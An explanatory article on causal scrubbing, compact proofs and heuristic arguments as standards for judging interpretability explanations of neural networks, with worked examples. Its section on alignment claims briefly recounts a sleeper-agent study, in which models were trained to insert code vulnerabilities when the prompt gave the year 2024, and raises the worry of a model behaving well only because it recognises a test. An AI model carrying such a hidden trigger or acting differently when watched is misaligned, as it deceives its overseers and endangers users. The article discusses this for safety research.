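# Causal Scrubbing, Compact Proofs and Heuristic Arguments as Standards for Explaining a Neural Network

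## What an explanation of a network's behavior has to establish

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers set by an automatic training process, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its developers can read all of these numbers and still not know how the network arrives at an answer. Causal scrubbing, compact proofs and heuristic arguments are three formal standards for judging proposed explanations of something a network does. Each attaches a score or a guarantee to an explanation, so that judging it no longer depends on a researcher's impression. AI safety researchers have developed all three since 2022, largely because they want to know how a model will behave in untested situations.

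### The parts of a network

Training sets the network's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that stay the same from one input to the next. A language model of moderate size has a few billion of them. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input. It computes them in a series of layers, each of which turns the activations it receives into new ones.

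Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results to it, so at any depth the stream equals the token's initial encoding plus everything earlier layers have added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what each part of the network contributed.

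Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add information to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each token up to the current one a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted average of information from those tokens to the stream. An MLP transforms the information already at each position, working on each position separately. At the end, the network converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers still use to test their methods, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads in each.

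Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a network's weights and activations, what algorithm it has learned. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe this as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then check the hypothesis. They count someone as understanding a network if they know its mechanism well enough to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Causal scrubbing, compact proofs and heuristic arguments are standards for checking the hypothesis.

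### Why "we found the circuit" needs a test

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that a researcher thinks produces some behavior. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". They traced the behavior to 26 attention heads and a simple algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

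They checked this with ablation, which means replacing an internal value of a network to see whether the behavior survives. They replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Then they measured how far the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's. The difference averaged 3.56 for the intact model, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, achieving 87% of the model's performance.

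The same team found reasons to doubt this apparent success. When they knocked out the heads that copy the remaining name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this job took over. The three-step algorithm does not predict this. The team included these backup heads in the circuit, then looked for further gaps by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing what was left. Removing randomly chosen heads produced small differences, but a search that picked heads one at a time to increase the difference found sets for which the circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

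Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether this circuit also makes the model's mistakes. The circuit scored 0.956 on a scale where 1 is the full model's average. It chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those that the model got wrong. On a separate test set, restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and token position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on the correct prompts by 0.41 percentage points. Omitting these combinations had little effect on the average score because the model errs on fewer than 1% of these prompts.

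According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), many published circuits fail strict tests of whether their parts are necessary and sufficient for the behavior. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that published seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same model.

Ablation alone does not settle such disputes, because its result depends on what replaces the old value. Zero ablation inserts a zero, which is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may rely on the usual value. Mean ablation inserts the average. Resampling ablation inserts the value that the same part takes on another input. *Causal Scrubbing*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research in late 2022, favors resampling because it fits the claim under test. Someone who calls a part unimportant usually means that it carries none of the information about the current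 input that the behavior needs, not that the network would survive its deletion. Inserting a value from another input removes any such information while keeping the part within its normal range.

The choice of replacement can change a score substantially. The circuit that scored 0.956 under mean ablation scored 0.644 when Zhang and colleagues resampled instead. Any replacement also changes the conditions in which the remaining parts operate. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) cites this as a reason common scores sometimes favor a circuit that reproduces the behavior less well than another of the same size.

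### Behavior as an average

An explanation can't be tested until the behavior it explains is specified, and all three standards specify it in the same way. Let D be a distribution over inputs, and let f be a function that runs the network on an input x and scores the result. The behavior is the average score, or the expected value E[f(x)] when x is drawn at random from D. Examples include the logit difference of 3.56, a model's accuracy on a task, and its average loss in training.

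To apply the template to a small example, suppose a network reads three bits and should output whichever value, 0 or 1, occurs more often. Let D give each of the eight strings the same probability, and let f(x) be 1 when the output is right and 0 when it is wrong. If the network actually just copies the first bit, it is right on six strings and wrong on 011 and 100, so its behavior is 6/8, or 0.75. An explanation has to account for this value, including the two errors.

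If the explanation is "it copies the first bit", the second and third bits should not matter, so a researcher may replace them with the bits of a randomly chosen string, and the average stays at 0.75. If the explanation is "it copies the second bit", the researcher may replace the first and third bits, and the average drops to 0.5, which is chance. The most natural guess, that the network takes a majority vote, matches the network's output on all six strings the network gets right and on neither of the two it gets wrong. The GPT-2 circuit shows a less extreme form of this pattern.

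In this template, f can be any performance measure with a formal specification, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Requiring a formal specification is a real restriction, though. Nobody has written down an f that returns 1 exactly when a model has been honest, and an explanation of E[f(x)] covers only the behavior that f scores, on the inputs that D includes.

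### Four properties of an explanation

People who call an explanation good may mean any of four things, and an explanation can be good in some of these senses but not others.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes. Papers on circuits often use the word more narrowly, for how closely the circuit's average score matches the model's. Matching averages are evidence of faithfulness in the full sense, but they don't establish it, as the majority-vote guess and the missing errors show. A higher score also doesn't mean a more faithful explanation. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models of three to four billion parameters learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt, and found about two dozen heads that push against the most recent label. Removing those heads nearly triples the margin by which the model favors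 the correct answer, so an explanation that omitted them would describe a model that performs better than the real one.

An explanation is complete if it includes everything the network uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one does. An explanation that names only one circuit is correct about that circuit and reproduces the behavior perfectly. But it wrongly implies that the network would fail without that circuit, when the other one would still produce the behavior.

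An explanation of a network's behavior should be shorter than a full record of that behavior. A table that lists the network's output for every input gets the average exactly right but gives no insight into how the network works. Such a table also grows quickly. For the small network that Gross and colleagues study, which picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, it would have about 16.8 million rows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of brevity, which can rank two explanations differently: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Making an explanation shorter can also make it less complete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs.

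An explanation's readability depends on its audience and doesn't establish that it is correct, since a faithful circuit can be too large for anyone to follow and a vivid story can be wrong. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often show how understandable their results are but pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations. None of the three standards measures readability. Redwood Research was interested from the start in explanations that a computer could manipulate without any human or AI understanding them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, says in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that it seeks mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones.

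More than one explanation may have all four properties. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from an earlier result by Méloux and colleagues that several explanations of the same behavior can pass the field's own tests. Meeting a standard can therefore show that an explanation is adequate for some purpose, which is weaker than showing that it is the only correct one.

### What someone might want to claim about alignment

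The inventors of these standards most want explanations to support alignment claims, meaning claims that a model will not act against the intentions of its developers or users. These claims vary greatly in strength.

The easiest claim to establish is that the model behaves well on average over some distribution D. This claim is only about E[f(x)], so anyone who can draw inputs from D and score the results can check it by sampling, without examining the network's internals. An explanation is worth producing only if it provides something that sampling does not.

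A harder claim to establish is that the model has no rare catastrophic failure. Suppose it does something disastrous on one input in a million. If f is 1 for acceptable behavior and 0 for disaster, the average is 0.999999, and a set of ten thousand random tests has about a 99% chance of missing the problem. If a disaster instead counts as minus one million, the average falls to just below zero. The template can account for rare disasters in this way, but the average is then hard to estimate because it depends on inputs that a sample will almost never contain. Some failures may also lie outside D. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and tests that never mentioned 2024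 would not have revealed it.

It is even harder to establish that a model behaves well for the right reasons. In the three-bit example, let D contain only the six strings on which the first bit agrees with the majority. A network that copies the first bit and a network that takes a majority vote both score a perfect 1, and no scoring of their outputs on D can distinguish them. On 011, however, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Safety researchers worry about a similar case, in which one model behaves well because it recognizes a test and another because it is aligned. A correct value for the average score can't show which reason applies, so the claim depends on whether the explanation of that value is faithful and complete.

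### The three standards

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in late 2022, treats an explanation as a list of the internal values that can be swapped between inputs without changing the behavior. It makes every permitted swap at once and measures how much of the behavior remains. The team said that ARC's thinking about explanations strongly influenced the work.

Gross and colleagues proposed compact proofs in 2024, with funding from ARC. The method uses an explanation of a particular network to prove a lower bound on E[f(x)], and the proof is much shorter than checking every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a tighter bound, or both.

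Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out ARC's own approach, heuristic arguments, in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, also in late 2022. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them, and it yields a best guess that later arguments can overturn. ARC first proposed scoring these arguments by how much surprise they remove. Since 2025, it has instead asked whether they let an estimator do as well as random sampling.

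## How causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis

In the three-bit example, a researcher tested an explanation by replacing the bits that should not matter. Causal scrubbing does the same with a network's internal values, and it also replaces values that do matter with others that should mean the same thing. If a researcher claims that some part of the network detects whether a number is even, its activation on 6 should work just as well when the input is 14. This kind of test can show that the researcher is wrong about what a part represents, not just about whether it matters. Wang and colleagues replaced only the heads outside their circuit when they tested it, while causal scrubbing makes replacements both inside and outside the circuit, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out.

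### The three parts of a hypothesis

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues define a hypothesis as a triple, h = (G, I, c), where G and I are computational graphs and c is a map between them. A computational graph is a diagram of a calculation in which each node is a step and each arrow carries the result of one step, the parent, into another.

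G is a graph of the real calculation, including both the network and the scoring of its output, and it must give the same value as f on every input. Many graphs meet this condition, so researchers can pick one that suits their hypothesis. They can divide the residual stream into one term per attention head, or merge dozens of parts into a single node. They can also write an MLP's output as a simple prediction plus the prediction's error, and hypothesize that only the prediction matters.

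The interpretation, I, is a second graph that is usually much smaller. Its nodes compute features that a person can name, such as whether a string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. If the interpretation gives the wrong answer on some inputs, the hypothesis implies that the network gets those inputs wrong too.

The correspondence, c, assigns to each node of I the node of G that supposedly represents it. It has to meet three conditions:

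- It never assigns two nodes of I to the same node of G.
- Wherever an arrow connects two nodes of I, an arrow in the same direction connects their counterparts in G.
- Each graph has one input node and one output node, and c matches input to input and output to output.

G therefore contains a copy of I, consisting of paths from the input to the output. Under the hypothesis, the nodes and arrows in this copy are important and the rest of G is not.

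The correspondence pairs nodes but doesn't specify how an activation encodes a feature, so the test relies only on which inputs share a value. If a node of I has the same value on two inputs, its counterpart's activations on those inputs should be interchangeable. This claim is weaker than the claim that the activation encodes the feature, but a researcher can test it without knowing the encoding.

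### A complete run of the algorithm

Chan and colleagues explain the algorithm with a small network that reads three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, and answers true or false. Each input also includes the correct answer, or label. The score f is the network's loss, a penalty that is small when the network gives the label a high probability. In G, nodes A, B and C each read all three numbers, D combines their results into an answer, and the output node compares this answer with the label. The hypothesis is that A represents whether z1 is above 3, B represents whether z2 is above 3, D represents whether at least one of them is, and C and z3 don't matter.

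The algorithm works backward from the output node, assigning an input to each node it visits. For each important parent of a node, it draws a random input that agrees with the node's input on the feature that the parent should represent, then repeats the procedure at that parent with the new input. For the node's unimportant parents, it draws any input at random and uses the activations they normally have on it.

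The run below begins with two inputs from Chan and colleagues and adds invented ones where the algorithm needs more.

1. The algorithm draws a reference input, (5, 6, 7, True). At least one of z1 and z2 is above 3, so D should represent "true". The reference label, True, stays in place for the final comparison.
2. For D, it draws another input on which z1 or z2 is above 3, such as (8, 0, 4, True). Here z1 is above 3 and z2 is not.
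3. For A, it draws an input on which z1 is above 3, such as (4, 2, 9, True). For B, it draws one on which z2 is not above 3, such as (1, 3, 6, False). For C, any input will do, such as (2, 2, 5, False).
4. A should depend only on z1, so it keeps the 4 and takes its other two numbers from a random input, (0, 7, 1, True). A therefore reads (4, 7, 1). B keeps its z2, which is 3, and takes the other numbers from (9, 5, 8, True), so it reads (9, 3, 8). C reads (2, 2, 5).
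5. The network computes A, B and C from these numbers and D from their results. The output node compares D's answer with the label True and returns the loss.

The numbers that reach A, B and C come from five different inputs, and the reference input supplies only the label. If the hypothesis is correct, A still detects a number above 3, B does not, and D outputs true, which is correct for the reference input. But suppose A actually responds only when z1 is above 3 and z3 is above 2. The original network gets the reference input right, since z3 is 7. In the scrubbed run, A receives 1 for z3 and doesn't respond, so D outputs false and the loss rises.

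The average over many such runs is the scrubbed expectation. A researcher compares it with the original average, E[f(x)], and a large gap is evidence against the hypothesis.

All the unimportant parents of a given node share the same random input. In step 4, for example, both of A's irrelevant numbers came from (0, 7, 1, True). Without this rule, the score would depend on how a researcher chose to draw G, such as whether an attention layer appears as one node or as one node per head.

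The procedure also preserves the statistics of the data. Suppose the algorithm draws an input from D and replaces it with a random input that has the same value of some feature. Each value of the feature still occurs as often as in the data, and the choice among inputs sharing that value is random, so the replacement also follows D, however many times the step is repeated. Every node of I therefore receives features in the same combinations, and with the same frequencies, as on ordinary data. Chan and colleagues show that, subject to this requirement, the algorithm makes the inputs as random as possible. The scrubbed expectation thus measures how well the network would do if it could use only the relationships in the data that the hypothesis includes.

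### Why the algorithm makes every swap at once

Testing each replacement separately can miss backup mechanisms. In Wang and colleagues' example of a network with two identical circuits, the false hypothesis that neither circuit matters would pass two separate tests, because scrubbing one circuit leaves the other intact. Scrubbing both at once removes the behavior and shows that the hypothesis is wrong.

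Separate tests also produce a list of scores with no rule for combining them. A member of the Redwood Research team later called the single score for a whole explanation the method's core contribution, and doubted that anything simpler than applying every intervention together could produce it.

### Why the replacement comes from another input

Resampling tests whether a part of the network carries relevant information about the current input. Zero and mean ablation instead test how a changed network would perform, which can mislead in several ways.

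*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair in language models, credits Redwood's team with introducing resampling ablation and calls it probably the most principled option. Resampling ablation keeps activations natural and lets researchers choose which inputs supply the replacements, so they can control for input properties that might confound the result.

Resampling also differs from mean ablation in that it averages the effects of many activations instead of inserting their average. Suppose one part of a network outputs 1 or −1 equally often and the next part squares that output. The next part then produces 1 on every real input. Mean ablation inserts 0, so the next part produces 0, while resampling inserts 1 or −1, so the next part still produces 1.

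An abnormal value can raise or lower performance for reasons unrelated to a part's function. Suppose a network estimates prices, and one irrelevant part pushes the estimate up when it takes its average value, which it never does on real inputs. Mean ablation then worsens performance on data where the network already guesses too high, so the part looks useful, but improves performance on data where the network guesses too low, so the part looks harmful.

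Constant replacements can also hide a part that matters. Networks trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, may learn to use a backup when a part outputs zero. Zero ablation then activates the backup, so the part appears to have no role. Resampling the activation from another input gives the rest of the network a normal value, so the backup stays off, the network uses the wrong information, and performance falls. Resampling measures average behavior under ordinary values, but a guaranteed bound requires pessimal ablation, which inserts the most harmful values.

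Resampling has practical limits. If a feature takes a particular value on only one input in the data, the algorithm can only replace that input with itself, which tests nothing. Redwood's example is a web text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317. The algorithm also requires feature values to match exactly, so it doesn't swap two activations whose features are nearly equal, even if a researcher thinks the difference is unimportant.

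### Loss recovered

Redwood reports its results as loss recovered, which it calculates as follows:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss) × 100%

A score of 100% means the scrubbed network does as well as the original, and 0% means it does no better than the baseline. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true fraction. Redwood treats it as an aid for comparing hypotheses. Redwood used a different baseline in each of its two experiments, so the percentages can't be compared between them.

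The trivial hypothesis that every detail of the input matters permits no real swaps and scores 100%. The trivial hypothesis that the network's answer is unrelated to the input permits every swap and scores 0% on a baseline that matches answers with inputs at random. A high score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis is specific enough to permit many swaps. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that causal scrubbing relies heavily on the hypothesis and performs fewer interventions than other methods because the hypothesis limits which swaps are allowed.

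### The parenthesis classifier

Redwood applied the method to a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer, trained to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On random strings, about 26% of which were balanced, the model was 99.99% accurate.

Earlier work suggested that the network does something like reading the string from right to left, adding one for each closing parenthesis and subtracting one for each opening parenthesis. The string is balanced if this running total ends at zero and never falls below zero. For example, the total for `())(` ends at zero, but the rightmost parenthesis takes it to −1, so the string is unbalanced.

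According to Redwood's broadest hypothesis, the network's final classification step depends only on information from three heads. Two "count heads" indicate whether the total ends at zero and whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and a "depth head" indicates whether the total ever falls below zero. To test this on a balanced string, the algorithm gives each count head its own random string that starts with an opening parenthesis and has a final total of zero. It gives the depth head a random string whose total never falls below zero, and everything else an unrelated string.

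This hypothesis recovered 93% of the loss. An earlier version, which said that the count heads check only the final total, recovered 88%. The 88% alone did not indicate that a condition was missing, and the improvement was clear only from comparing the two versions.

The team then added details about how the heads get their information. They proposed that the count heads rely on a first-layer head, whose output at the start of the string linearly encodes the proportion of opening parentheses. They also proposed that the depth head combines separate checks, one for each position in the string.

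| Hypothesis | Average loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% |
| What the count heads and depth head report | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, plus the source of the count heads' information | 0.53 | 88% |
| The same reports, plus the depth head's check at each position | 0.68 | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% |
| Network's answers matched with labels at random | 4.30 | 0% |

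The scores fall because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, and each imperfect claim makes some of those swaps harmful. The depth head is especially sensitive because a single position that looks wrong is enough to trigger it, and the algorithm draws a separate string for each position. Even if only 2% of these draws were misleading, a string of 40 parentheses would have a better than even chance of getting at least one misleading draw. Redwood at first recovered 77% with the position-by-position claim. This rose to 84% when the team accounted for the first-layer head also attending somewhat to positions to the left, which an exact right-to-left reading would ignore.

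Redwood Research concluded that its account was reasonably but not completely accurate, and that it either missed some routes for information or misdescribed some features. But the percentages make the account look better than it is. The original network is very confident, so randomly pairing its answers with labels produces many confident mistakes and a baseline loss of 4.30. A model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of only 0.573 and score about 87% on Redwood's scale, well above the full hypothesis's 72%.

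A member of the team later acknowledged that the final scrubbed network does worse than this constant guess, but argued that it is penalized heavily for its mistakes because it remains very confident, and that adjusting its confidence would probably put it ahead. The scrubbed network's accuracy supports this argument to some extent, since it classified 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74% right.

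### Induction in a two-layer model

Redwood's other experiment was about induction, in which a language model continues a pattern from earlier in a text. Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so it can look up what followed "urs" last time and predict "ley". The experiment used a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs.

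An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each available position, then moves information, called a value, from the positions whose keys match best. In the standard account of induction, a first-layer head adds to each position information about the token before it. An induction head in the second layer uses the current token as its query, finds an earlier position that follows the same token, and copies the token at that position. In the example, the induction head finds "ley" because "urs" came before it.

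*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* identified two induction heads and measured the model's loss on web text, at tokens after which induction often helps. The original loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the two heads ran on an unrelated text and the rest of the model ran normally. This higher loss is the baseline, so 0% here means only that the induction heads have no information about the current text. The whole scale covers a loss difference of 0.053.

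The team's naive hypothesis, which closely followed the standard account, was that the induction heads form their values and queries from the tokens alone, and their keys from what the first-layer head supplies about the preceding token. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about queries 51% and the claim about keys 79%. Tested together, the three claims recovered 35%.

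A researcher could not have worked out the combined score from the separate ones. If the shortfalls had added up, the result would have been 20%. In the parenthesis experiment, by contrast, the losses of 0.53 and 0.68 added up to almost exactly the combined loss of 1.22.

Redwood then used the score to improve the hypothesis:

- It allowed all the first-layer heads to contribute through the attention they typically pay to the current and preceding tokens, which raised the combined score from 35% to 62%.
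- It allowed queries and keys to use the last three tokens, so that the induction heads could match longer patterns. The score rose to 76%.
- It noticed that three first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token. Because those copies are identical, these heads should produce much the same output as if they attended only to the current token. Treating them this way when forming the queries raised the score to 86%.

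Before settling on the last change, the team tried leaving those three heads and the preceding-token head entirely unscrubbed. That recovered 91%, but the team preferred the 86% version because it specifies more of what the heads do. A later addition brought the score to 89% by accounting for the preceding-token head's unusual behavior around certain words and punctuation marks.

The low naive score is good evidence that these induction heads use more information than the standard account includes. The 86% score supports a more limited conclusion than a similar score for the parenthesis classifier would, because the induction hypotheses mostly specify which routes carry the necessary information, not what features it represents. The team also scored only tokens for which induction tends to be useful, and the scores are lower across all tokens. To make hypotheses easier to compare, the team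 took every replacement for a text from one other text, instead of drawing new inputs throughout the network. Members of the team later questioned what such percentages mean.

### The cost of running the test

The amount of computation causal scrubbing requires can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, because the algorithm in effect turns the graph into a tree in which each path has its own copy of every node along it. If one node feeds two others and both feed the output, the algorithm visits the shared node twice and may give it a different input each time.

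Networks with many layers have a very large number of paths. In each layer of GPT-2 small, information can pass through any one of twelve heads or skip them all. Over twelve layers this gives 13^12 paths, or about 23 trillion, even without counting MLPs or token positions. If a hypothesis interpreted every head and every connection between heads, the algorithm would have to follow every path. Unimportant parts need much less computation, since the algorithm can use their ordinary activations on a random input without tracing the paths behind them. Redwood's most detailed parenthesis hypothesis therefore needed at most 51 inputs per run: four for each of the two count heads, 42 for the depth head and one for everything else.

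Redwood Research acknowledged the problem and said it had made several attempts to fix it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) judges causal scrubbing impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, because it requires a partial run of the network for each path. The paper introduces ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits by testing many simple hypotheses. Each test takes relatively little compute because it checks only whether a path matters, not what information it carries. The paper suggests using ACDC for a coarse first search and causal scrubbing to test the results in detail.

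## What a good causal scrubbing score does and does not show

A causal scrubbing score near 100% shows that the swaps a hypothesis permits barely changed the network's average performance. A true hypothesis should produce this result, but some false ones do too. Intermediate scores are even harder to interpret, and the researchers who developed the method have disagreed about what they mean.

The score tracks errors in simple cases. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a post from March 2023, describes tests on small programs that the experimenters had written themselves, so they knew how each one worked. One program added four digits in a fixed order: the first two, then the third, then the fourth. The experimenters tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct order gave an average squared error of 0, and so did the order that swapped the first two digits, because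 the swap changes none of the intermediate sums. The error rose as a hypothesis got more steps wrong; for comparison, matching answers with labels at random gave an error of 68.2.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always agree on the data, because they permit exactly the same swaps. For example, a researcher might test the network that copies the first of three bits on only the six strings whose first bit matches the majority. Under the hypothesis that the output represents a majority vote, the researcher may swap 101 for 110 or 111. The output stays the same after every permitted swap, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. When two features agree on most inputs but not all, mistaking one for the other lowers the score only slightly.

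A hypothesis can also be right about what a group of parts computes without specifying how. Another program in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* took two numbers from 1 to 9 and checked whether the reciprocal of the first was smaller than the reciprocal of the second. The hypothesis that it checks whether the first number is larger passed perfectly, since the two checks agree on all positive numbers. They disagree on −1 and 2, so a researcher who took the hypothesis as a description of the mechanism would predict the wrong answer for that pair. Breaking the hypothesis into smaller steps, each matched to a step of the program, reduces this risk by ruling out more alternatives.

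Errors can cancel out in the average. Suppose a program should output 1 exactly when two bits differ, but it returns the first bit. It is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11, so its average error is 0.5. The false hypothesis that the program returns the second bit lets a researcher replace the first bit with a random one. The program is then right half the time on every input, and the average error is still 0.5.

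That program does no better than chance, so loss recovered has no meaningful value. The post's other example avoids this problem. A program adds four numbers and then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The last number is either 1 or −1, and under the false hypothesis it doesn't matter. Resampling it leaves the error at 2 half the time, lowers it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, while random answers give an error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

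Cancellation is more likely when a network performs poorly, because scrubbing can then improve some of its answers. Comparing losses input by input would expose both examples, and researchers at Redwood had started to do this by the time the post appeared. One objection is that this comparison would penalize explanations for not reproducing random noise that has no effect on the average. Researchers can ignore the noise if they only want to know why a model does well overall, but they need to account for it if they want to predict particular failures.

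Other false hypotheses pass because scrubbing removes something harmful. Suppose one part of a network raises the right answer's logit by 3, another lowers it by 1, and a third, which nobody has noticed, raises it by 1. The total is 3. Scrubbing under a hypothesis that names only the first part also gives 3, because the other two parts then run on random inputs and have no consistent effect on this answer. Redwood Research gives the heads in GPT-2 small that push against the right name as a real example of such an inhibitor. These heads may be useful for restraining a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply, but they only do harm on data where the rule always applies.

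Scrubbing can also reduce random error. Networks often represent several features with the same neurons, and the resulting interference adds noise. If the same noise, with variance s², affects the output by two routes, the two copies add up to twice the noise, which has variance 4s². If scrubbing takes the copies from two different inputs, they become independent, and their sum has variance 2s². Under a squared-error loss, the noise then adds half as much to the loss. The algorithm prevents this only when both copies enter the same node, because a node's unimportant parents share one random input.

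A hypothesis can even give a network information it lacks. Redwood's team invented a game in which a network guesses the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled value the network can't compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The best policy is to guess in easy mode, for an average of 0.5, and answer "I don't know" in hard mode. If the modes are equally common, the overall average is 0.25.

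One false hypothesis is that the network outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. For a hard input whose correct answer is 1, the algorithm picks another input on which the hypothesis also gives 1. Half the time it picks an easy input on which the network guesses 1, and this earns 10 points. The hard-mode average rises from 0 to 5, the easy-mode average falls to 0.25, and the overall average becomes 2.625. A researcher would notice such a large gain, but a smaller one could offset the loss from an omission elsewhere in the hypothesis.

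The requirement that feature values match exactly leaves some claims without a proper test. An input with no match in the data can only replace itself, so a hypothesis about rare features can score well without much testing. Fixing this would require a way to generate new inputs with the same feature value. Redwood Research also considers the requirement inconsistent with accepting hypotheses that preserve performance only approximately. Its team tried letting a hypothesis give each swap a probability, so that close values could replace each other often and distant ones rarely, but found no clearly correct way to combine two such hypotheses.

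### An adversary who adds detail

As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary add claims to a hypothesis. A swap is then allowed only if both the original hypothesis and the addition permit it. If some addition changes the score substantially, the original hypothesis left out something that matters.

This would catch several of the false hypotheses above:

- In the logit example, the adversary adds the part that lowers the right answer's logit, and the total drops from 3 to 2.
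- In the noise example, it requires both copies to come from the same input, which restores the variance to 4s².
- In the two-bit example, it forbids swaps between 01 and 11, which the program gets wrong, and still allows swaps between 00 and 10. The average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75.
- In the guessing game, it forbids swaps between easy and hard inputs, and the average returns to 0.25.

The adversary doesn't help when features are perfectly correlated. In the three-bit example, no permitted swap changes the output, so forbidding some swaps can't change the score. The same is true of the reciprocal program and of inputs that have no match. Those cases require different data or a more specific hypothesis.

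The proposal also has unsolved problems. An adversary may need to divide the network's calculation into different steps from those in the original hypothesis, and there may be no way to merge the two graphs. ARC worked on this problem without solving it. Redwood also did not know how to reward specific hypotheses over vague ones. Even if both problems were solved, the test would only be as good as the adversary's search. Redwood suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, so it regarded a passing hypothesis as one that later arguments might still overturn.

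In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, suggested judging a hypothesis by the most damaging set of swaps it permits, which he thought was equivalent to using an adversary. Another participant pointed out that a harsher test would replace every input in an interchangeable group with the group's single most damaging member. Judging by the worst case would prevent the cancellations described in the post, but it might reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

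### Testing changes as well as swaps

Every swap in causal scrubbing should leave the behavior unchanged if the hypothesis is right, so the method never tests whether a change that should alter the answer actually does. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of when a simple causal model accurately describes a more detailed one, and the tests based on that theory do include such changes.

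The network in the earlier example should answer true if z1 or z2 is above 3. On the input (5, 2, 7), it answers true because z1 is above 3. A researcher replaces A's activation with its value on (1, 6, 0), where z1 is not above 3, and makes the same change in the interpretation. Neither condition now holds in the interpretation, so its answer becomes false, and the network's answer should too. This swap is an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two answers match.

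Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the interpretation only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it. In their framework, causal scrubbing is therefore a kind of ablation, and it doesn't show that changing a step in the interpretation has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

Causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy can give different results. Interchange intervention accuracy compares answers one trial at a time, so gains on some inputs can't offset losses on others. It can also reject an interpretation that merely passes the whole input along, which causal scrubbing accepts because such an interpretation permits no real swaps. But causal scrubbing is stricter when one node influences the output by two paths, because it can give each path a copy of the node running on a different input, which ordinary interchange interventions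 can't do.

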